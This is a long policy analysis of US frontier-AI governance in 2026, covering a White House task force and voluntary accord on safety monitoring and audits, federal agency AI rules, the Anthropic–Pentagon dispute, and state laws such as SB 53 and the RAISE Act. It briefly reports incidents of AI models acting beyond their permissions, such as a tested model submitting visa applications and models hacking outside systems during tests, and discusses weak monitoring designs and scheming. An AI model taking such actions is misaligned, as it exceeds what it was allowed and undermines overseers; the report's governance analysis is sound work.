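Before the task force had a charter, its leaders told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and correct it immediately. They were responding to an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model being tested had submitted visa applications. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. The leaders warned that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would not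 be tolerated, in a message quoted by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

The instruction went further than the accord, since none of the accord's four layers requires a company to tell the government about an incident. But no statute backed the task force, so compliance depended on what companies thought officials might do to them if they ignored the instruction. OpenAI's cooperation over GPT-5.6 in June probably depended on the same concern.

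The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October 2026. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that this started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. Counting from the meeting, the period ends on 12 February 2027.

Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the accord. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). If it works, it will fill one of the larger gaps in federal policy, because until now officials have learned about most incidents through companies' voluntary disclosures.

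At the October meeting, the task force also agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The report is to evaluate risks to computer networks and critical infrastructure, risks from biology and other dual-use work, and "model control and accountability". The last subject goes beyond the 2025 AI Action Plan, which did not list loss of control among its national security risks. But the phrase is broad, and the advisers could spend most of their effort on accountability, meaning who is responsible when a model causes damage.

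According to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg, the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

### The dates of 3 December

The accord had no deadlines. On 3 December Clayton and his three vice chairs met the six companies, with Kratsios also attending. The White House published what they had agreed that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan 2026) gives the dates, which the table matches to the layers of the accord.

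| Deadline | What each company is to do | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Second |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Third |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | First |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | First |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent committee of directors to meet and review compliance | Fourth |

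A company that had done nothing since September would have only four weeks to find an auditor and negotiate a contract. The deadlines are no more binding than the accord, which Semafor called "nonbinding" in a report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

Some of the wording in the December list is weaker than in the September accord. The accord has the internal team check that the controls work, while the December list has it "monitor model safety", which could also describe the job of the people who run the controls. If a company gives both jobs to the same staff, it loses the check that the second layer was meant to provide. The companies also promised only to "aim" to hold the board meeting by the end of January, so a company could miss that date and still claim to have kept its word.

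The order of the steps is also awkward, because the auditors are due by the end of December, a month before the minimum standards. For the first few weeks an auditor may have no finished standards to audit against, though a good one could use the time to point out weaknesses in the company's draft. The standards are internal, so each of the six companies could adopt a different set. The September agreement to develop common standards still has no date.

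The task force's 120 days end twelve days after the January deadlines. By then, Clayton's working group can find out whether each company has a team, an auditor and a set of standards, but it will have almost no time to learn whether any of them work.

### What an auditor would have to do

The third layer, which the signatories described in a single sentence, has attracted the most criticism because it is the only one involving anyone outside the company.

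The auditor must be "independent", but the accord does not define the word. The company chooses the auditor and presumably pays it. That is also normal in financial auditing, but there US law bars an audit firm from selling many other services to the same client, and a public board inspects the firms that audit listed companies. The accord has no such safeguards. A consultancy that helped design a company's controls could later assess them, and an evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer could still call itself independent.

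Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance services, so it would benefit if companies had to use accredited firms, but the question is still a good one. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse for outside evaluators, which would partly answer it.

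It is also unclear how much the auditor may see. An auditor who could use only the public version of a model, with the outer filters that CAISI avoids in its tests, might mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. To judge controls during training, the auditor would also need the company's internal logs, probably including records of what went wrong. Trump told reporters that it was very hard for anybody to come and "get into these models" because they are so complex. If he meant outside inspectors, that would make audits under his accord difficult.

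The audit standard is probably the most serious gap. The auditor is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a developer designs a monitor to read one in every hundred of its agents' sessions, and the auditor confirms that it does, the control is operating as intended even though nobody looks at the other 99. A strict company could therefore fail its audit while a careless one passes. The minimum standards due in January could help if the companies set them high and auditors comment on the standards as well as on compliance.

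Under the accord, the auditor's findings go to the board committee, and the company doesn't have to publish them or send them to the government. As with CAISI's private tests, there are reasons to keep the details confidential until the company has fixed any problems. Engineers may also speak more openly to an auditor if the report won't appear in the press. But without even a later summary, customers and legislators would have to take the company's word that the audit went well.

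The companies also set no deadline for finishing an audit, as Stan points out. A company can meet the December deadline just by hiring an auditor. Frontier models change every few months, so a year-long audit could describe controls for a model the company no longer sells.

### A start, or a substitute for rules

Supporters see this vagueness as natural in a first step. Zuckerberg told reporters after the meeting that the accord was a start and "isn't the only thing we will ever do". Huang said there was no conflict between innovation and safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open.

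Reasonable arguments support this view. Nobody yet knows how best to audit a frontier model, and detailed rules written in September 2026 might have fixed the wrong methods in place. A voluntary agreement let the companies start within three months, when Congress had passed nothing comparable. Even a vague promise of outside assessment gives employees, directors and journalists something specific to ask about.

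Critics doubt that companies will fill the gaps if doing so takes money or time. Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing AI's harms would require legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition that drives developers to make unsafe decisions. Two weeks before the signing, Nguyen had argued that voluntary commitments were a start but that real safety would need enforceable standards and independent oversight. His view carries some weight because he used to work for the NSA, which decides which models the June order covers.

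Pascal's point about competition is harder for the accord's defenders to answer. If the report about OpenAI's emails is accurate, the company rushed its testing despite internal warnings. The accord does not remove the competitive pressure to do this. A developer that gives its auditor full access and waits for the results may release its next model later than a rival that does neither, and both could truthfully say they had kept the promise. Common minimum standards would reduce this disadvantage for careful companies, so at least some signatories have a commercial reason to want them.

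Outsiders will be able to check a little of this, because each company is supposed to announce its roadmap by 31 December. It does not have to disclose its auditor, the terms of the contract or the members of its monitoring team.

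## What limits apply to the government's own use of AI?

A president can bind federal agencies without a vote in Congress, so the government's rules for its own AI are more binding than anything it asks of developers. Civilian agencies follow two memoranda that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. Agencies must test and oversee AI that strongly affects people's rights or safety, and must usually offer an appeal. Military and intelligence systems are exempt from the memoranda and fall under a June 2026 presidential directive, which provides for a classified annex.

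The directive followed a public fight between the Department of War and Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Two courts have since ruled in opposite ways on the designation under different statutes, and the litigation was ongoing in late November.

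### High-impact AI in civilian agencies

In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), OMB director Vought (2025) told agencies to adopt AI faster but kept compulsory safeguards for "high-impact" uses. The memorandum replaced a Biden-era one on AI use. It also covers independent regulators, which Biden's 2023 order had only encouraged to act.

A use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects civil rights, privacy, health, safety, critical infrastructure, or access to things such as housing, credit and public services. Significant effects on sensitive government assets, including classified information, also count. A use can be high-impact even if a person approves the final decision. Stopping a benefit payment mainly because a model flagged it as fraud is a high-impact use,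 but using the same model only to draft the letter to the claimant probably isn't.

Vought listed 15 kinds of AI use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including traffic control, robots that could injure people, work with dangerous biological agents, medical diagnosis and identifying criminal suspects. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. Agencies must follow seven practices for high-impact uses.

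| Practice | What the agency has to do |
|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test for realistic conditions; without access to the model itself, send it queries and study the answers |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, costs and effects on rights; get comments from a reviewer who did not work on the system; have an official sign to accept the risk |
| Monitoring | Keep testing after launch and look for harm or unexpected changes |
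| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output and manage the risks |
| Human oversight | Make sure people can intervene and, when practicable, build in a fail-safe |
| Appeals | Offer affected people a timely human review, when appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate |

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were meeting these requirements, and must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. Phrases such as "when practicable" give them a lot of discretion. This is sometimes justified, since an automatic safety system may have to act before anybody could approve it.

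These rules depend on how an agency uses a model, regardless of the model's capabilities. A frontier model running as an agent inside an agency's network could fall outside the rules if its assigned task is routine. That is a weakness given the incidents of summer 2026, in which models broke into outside systems while working on tests. A monitoring rule based on an agent's permissions would cover such cases better.

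### Waivers and pilots

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the seven practices for a particular system. The officer must first find in writing, after a risk assessment, that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary with its reasons. Small, temporary pilot programmes are exempt without a waiver if the chief AI officer certifies them, though agencies should still apply the practices where they can.

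Publication is a check on waivers because it lets journalists and legislators see which safeguards an agency has dropped. But the officer who decides on waivers is also responsible for promoting AI. An OMB fact sheet quoted by the trade publication MeriTalk described these officers as "change agents and AI advocates". An official whose success depends on adoption has a reason to see safeguards as obstacles. The independent reviewer works for the same agency and can comment on a system but not block it.

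### What agencies ask of sellers

The second memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing. According to MeriTalk, it directs agencies to buy "effective and trustworthy" AI quickly and at a reasonable cost, and to judge early whether a purchase is likely to involve high-impact uses. Early judgement matters because an agency has little bargaining power left if it discovers after signing a contract that it needs access for testing.

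Vought's advice on contracts in M-25-21 is mostly about data and value for money. Agencies should avoid depending on one seller, and their contracts should stop sellers from training commercial products on government data without permission. He also encourages agencies to keep testing what they buy and to check that the developer did not train the model on the test questions. Little of this is compulsory, and none of it requires a developer to contain or monitor its models during training.

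In July 2025 Trump added an order against federal use of AI models that contain ideological bias. M-25-21 still guided civilian agencies in June 2026, when Trump told officials to make the rules for national security systems consistent with it to the extent appropriate.

### Two limits in a Pentagon contract

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of what went wrong. Anthropic's terms for the military already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

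In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform, officials told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but gave it three days to agree. If it didn't, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

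The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. His formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower, excluding Anthropic from supplying the department's national security systems.

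Emil Michael, the undersecretary who now helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, gave the reasons for the designation in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that the model could contain hidden backdoors, and that the company had become hostile in the press. On 4 March, a day after the designation, he told Amodei in an email about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here."

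### Two courts and two statutes

The department had relied on two procurement laws, and challenges to them go to different courts. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on defence systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early decision | 26 March: blocked the government's actions for the time being | 8 April: left the designation in force |
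| Main decision | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

Judge Lin's (2026) initial order blocking the government's actions expressly left the department free to stop using Claude and switch suppliers. In August, Lin ruled that Trump and Hegseth had gone much further than changing suppliers and had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had also not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand.

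The first law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. Undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

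Lin also thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, and agencies were soon discussing how to use its Mythos model. This is strong evidence about motive, but the government could need Anthropic's models and still distrust the company. A military that depends heavily on one model has more reason to worry about the company that makes it.

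The Washington judges gave the department much more latitude. In April they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military purchasing during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier could be enough to justify the label, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported. Those two, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, formed the majority in September and held that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

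The two rulings are compatible. The department may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them. But under Lin's ruling, which the government could still appeal, the government-wide ban and the wider boycott by defence contractors are unlawful.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the September decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

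### Who should limit military use?

The government mainly appeals to democratic authority. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress makes the laws that limit them, but nobody elected Anthropic. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of essential AI creates too much uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

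Michael's best example was a December 2025 meeting where, he said, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for permission to go beyond one of the limits. A commander under attack can't wait for a company's permission. The department also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei told officials before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

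Amodei agreed that the government makes military decisions. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that its developer knew its failures best. He said AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

The reliability argument is easier to settle because the department can test Claude and publish or share the results. A model that fails those tests should not control weapons, whatever the contract allows. The surveillance argument is about what the law should permit, which a company has no special authority to decide. But an "all lawful uses" standard protects people only as well as the law does, and the main policy on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that the secretary can revise.

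In my view of the contract dispute, neither side needed the designation to get what it was entitled to.

The legal blog Notice & Comment pointed out that the department bypassed ordinary procurement channels and invoked a rarely used law. The department could instead have ended the agreement and bought from a competitor, and Anthropic could have declined to sell.

### The June 2026 directive

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, three days after his order on pre-release reviews. It replaced Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 and the accompanying guidance. That guidance listed forbidden uses of AI, such as removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The public text of Trump's directive has no comparable list, though it rules out censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance.

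The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* says that Biden's memorandum burdened agencies with ideological mandates and left them dependent on single suppliers. The privacy group EPIC disagreed. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the directive's references to constitutional rights and privacy "lip service".

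A Trump directive required agencies to test AI systems and make sure they are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Defence and intelligence officials had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard testing methods for White House review. Some of these methods may stay secret, because the directive calls for publication only "where appropriate". A classified annex, due by 3 September, was to cover "sensitive national security issues", so outsiders cannot tell whether it adds limits or exceptions.

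The directive does not itself require human judgement over the use of force. That requirement comes from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels" of human judgement but does not clearly require a person to approve each attack. Trump ordered Hegseth to update the Pentagon policy by 3 September and review it every year. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the update might relax the requirements for some lower-risk systems. The law firm Crowell & Moring saw the potential for a radical change in AI-enabled warfare (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

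Other provisions look like a response to the Anthropic dispute. In May, Politico reported that the White House was considering an order to stop companies from "interfering" with the government's use of AI, according to AI Law Wiki. The June directive requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially change a system the military depends on without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" against the directive's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

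It is unclear whether insisting on limits like Anthropic's would count as such a pattern. A supplier that expects it to count may not disclose a model's weaknesses, which would make the military's AI less safe.

### Control of the system and control of the supplier

Officials use "control" in two senses in this dispute. The first is people's ability to monitor an AI system and correct it, which the directive calls controllability. The second is the government's control over its supplier, which means that no company can withdraw or restrict a system the military relies on.

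The government can have a reliable model without being independent of its supplier, and vice versa. If it owned a model outright and the developer had no say in its use, the model might still deceive its operators or attack the wrong target. A well-behaved model could become useless in a crisis if its developer could switch it off. "All lawful uses" clauses address only the government's dependence on the supplier and do not make a model more predictable.

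Sometimes the two aims conflict. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw might want to suspend its model everywhere at once, but under the directive it would need the government's approval to disable a military system. This requirement is reasonable because a sudden shutdown could also lead to deaths, but it means the department needs its own staff who can quickly judge a developer's warning.

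A supplier can also influence how a model behaves without having access to it after delivery. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests because the agency was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Testing before deployment is the main protection against such problems, and it can serve both kinds of control if testers look for unwanted actions as well as unwanted refusals.

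After deployment, the department has to do most of the monitoring itself. Anthropic promised in the September accord to monitor its frontier models in use, but it cannot see the military's prompts to Claude or the risk scores that the system records. Unless the department shares that information, the company's monitors and auditors cannot find out how Claude behaves in military use.

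## What have Congress and the states done?

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law requiring AI companies to test, contain or report on their most capable models. It has legislated on AI mainly through the annual defence bills, whose AI provisions mostly assign tasks to the Pentagon. Three states have gone further. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and an Illinois law also takes effect in 2027.

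Trump and leading Republicans in Congress have tried since 2025 to override state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on such laws in July 2025, and Trump's December 2025 executive order left them in force. Since then the debate has shifted to what federal rules, if any, Congress should offer in exchange for overriding state laws.

### What the defence bills contain

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, so legislators often attach to it measures that would struggle to pass alone. Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has happened this way, according to Kraus's *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026). The act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, has a subtitle on AI in its part on cyberspace (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in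 the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026).

Its most forward-looking provision creates an AI Futures Steering Committee in the Pentagon. The committee must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any existing system, and for reducing its risks. The bill text quoted by DefenseScoop (2025) includes systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that can match people at any intellectual task. The committee must also study which kinds of model might lead to such AI. Its mandate is broader than that of CAISI, which concentrates on "demonstrable risks", but its policy will apply only to the Pentagon.

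LawAI, a legal research group, also highlights the act's framework for assessing and overseeing AI models, isolated environments for testing them, and physical and cybersecurity requirements for AI that the military buys. The act bans certain foreign AI products, including DeepSeek's. The purchasing requirements could improve security at companies that want military contracts, but a developer can avoid them by not selling to the Pentagon.

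The next defence bill was still unfinished in early December. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, MeriTalk reported. An earlier subcommittee draft proposed a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. This could give the military a record of how its own AI fails, which would be useful after the disputes over Claude's reliability. The House Rules Committee's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December and still without a bill number, includes a trial of automated tools for protecting the data in AI systems.

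### The moratorium that failed twice

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress usually does this by setting a national rule and barring states from adding their own. The 2025 moratorium was unusual because it would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws without replacing them with any federal safety rule.

The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025 as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Senators then tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, so that states would risk losing funds if they kept their AI laws, and discussed shortening it to five years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the Republican who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise with another Republican, Marsha Blackburn, failed.

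Republican leaders tried again in November to preempt state AI laws, using the defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump supported them, but legislators from both parties resisted, and the compromise text released in early December left preemption out, according to MeriTalk.

### What the December 2025 order does

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025, only days after the defence bill negotiators had dropped preemption. With no statute to enforce, he relied on lawsuits, federal money and existing agencies:

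- The Attorney General had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list state laws it considered onerous, including any that make models alter truthful outputs.
- States with such laws could lose access to part of a $42 billion broadband programme, namely the money not needed for building networks. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants.
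- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws on AI outputs.

Trump also told his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress, but to exempt state laws on child safety, most data centre infrastructure and the states' own purchases of AI.

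None of this cancelled a state law, because a president does not have that power. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override conflicting state laws. An executive order can do the same only if it rests on a power that one of these gives the president. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that, without authorisation from Congress, President George W. Bush could not use a memorandum to override Texas's limits on criminal appeals, even to carry out an international court's judgment.

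A federal agency's rule can displace state law only if it falls within powers Congress has given the agency. No statute clearly directs the Federal Communications Commission to regulate AI models, so companies or states could challenge any rule it issued to displace state AI laws.

The Justice Department can ask a court to strike down a state law. It could argue that the law conflicts with an existing federal statute, unfairly burdens trade between states, or violates free speech by forcing companies to publish information. The first argument is weak against a frontier safety law because hardly any federal law covers the subject. The second became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork even though most of the affected farms were in other states. The free speech argument is probably the most promising, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act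 mostly require disclosure. xAI used a similar argument in December 2025, when it sued California over a separate law that requires developers to describe their training data.

The funding conditions also have a legal weakness. Congress controls federal spending, and an agency cannot simply add conditions to money Congress has already promised on other terms. But a state might still hesitate to pass a law if it could spend years in court recovering its broadband grant. This deterrent may be the order's main practical effect, though it didn't stop New York or Illinois. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, eight days after Trump signed his order.

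### What Congress might offer in return

In March 2026 the White House published the legislative framework promised in the order. The White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens, and in particular to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI. States would keep their general laws on matters such as fraud and child protection. The White House also advised against creating a new federal body to write AI rules. Under this plan Congress would have overridden most of SB 53 without adopting a comparable federal law.

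Two later drafts offered much more in exchange. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The table of contents of the draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), lists transparency for frontier AI, audits by "independent verification organizations" and protection for whistleblowers. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. In return, states could not enforce laws on AI model development for three years.

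The draft would also write existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*), and it has a section on CAISI. That could give CAISI, a testing centre with no statute of its own, some stability.

The draft satisfied neither side of the safety debate. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups opposed it. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The three-year limit is a reasonable answer to some of these objections because it would make Congress return to the subject. But a state that had built an enforcement office might not be able to restart it quickly afterward.

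In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters, reports that their draft would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. The blocking power would be a far bigger change than the duty of care. Trump had expressly said in his June order on pre-release reviews that he was not authorising mandatory licensing, and in his March framework he had asked for as few burdens as possible.

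These were among dozens of AI bills before Congress in September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The table shows the main proposals on frontier risk. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Make developers take part in Energy Department tests before deploying advanced AI | Introduced September 2025 |
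| AI LEAD Act | Senators Dick Durbin (Democrat) and Hawley | Let people sue developers over harm from defective AI systems | Introduced September 2025 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Senator Chuck Grassley (Republican) and others | Protect workers who report AI security flaws or violations | Introduced May 2025 |
| Great American AI Act | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan | Require disclosure and audits; suspend state laws on AI development for three years | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
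| Senate draft | Senate negotiators | Impose a duty of care; allow the government to block models; override state laws | In negotiation, September 2026 |

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill deals most directly with AI control. It would have the Energy Department test models for loss of control and for scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people supervising it. A company that deployed a covered model without taking part in the tests could be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill therefore comes close to licensing, although a company would only have to take part, not reach a particular score.

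Durbin and Hawley's bill would let courts decide, after harm has occurred, whether a developer had designed its product carelessly or failed to warn users. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful without requiring officials to know in advance which precautions are best. It works less well for the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay for damage far larger than its own value, and a lawsuit comes too late to contain a model that has escaped.

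### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin (2025)). State senator Scott Wiener wrote both.

The text in 's collection applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

The compute threshold in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) matches the one in Biden's 2023 order and is ten times the European Union's. It includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

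The California law targets catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

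A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights. It must also cover models used only inside the company, including the risk that a model evades oversight. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

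Developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards, so one with a vague framework has less to comply with than one with a strict framework. Audits under the September accord have a similar problem, but in California a developer that breaks its promises can be penalized. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation in a civil case, and Morrison Foerster (2025) confirms that enforcement belongs to that office.

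### New York's RAISE Act

Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act after agreeing with legislators to amend it later, according to A&O Shearman. The amended text, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies much of SB 53 word for word, including the definitions of catastrophic risk and of a reportable incident. It differs mainly in requiring registration and faster reporting, and in setting higher penalties for repeated violations.

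| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | Same |
| Large developers | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same |
| What they publish | Safety framework; risk summary with each new model | Same, but the framework must go into detail |
| Reporting a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened |
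| Imminent danger to life | Tell a suitable authority within 24 hours | Same |
| Risks from internal use | Confidential summary to the state, normally every three months | Same |
| Registration | None | Required, with renewal at least every two years |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about new models, but New York's penalties of $1 million and $3 million apply only to large developers. A first penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, so these companies may worry more about bad publicity.

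Registration may be the stricter tool. Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement identifying their main owners and contacts. A company that fails to register can be fined $1,000 a day. Registered companies share the cost of the office that supervises them, so it has a source of income that doesn't depend on the yearly state budget, whereas CAISI relies on Congress for funding.

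New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. Companies have until 1 January to register.

Unlike the other two states, Illinois mandates yearly independent audits of developers' safety practices, under SB 315 (Edinger 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026. The six companies that joined the September accord have promised to hire auditors, but in Illinois audits will be a legal duty.

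### The first tests of SB 53

In the Hugging Face breach of summer 2026, OpenAI's models hacked another company. The breach looks like the kind of event an incident reporting law should catch, but SB 53 did not cover it, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

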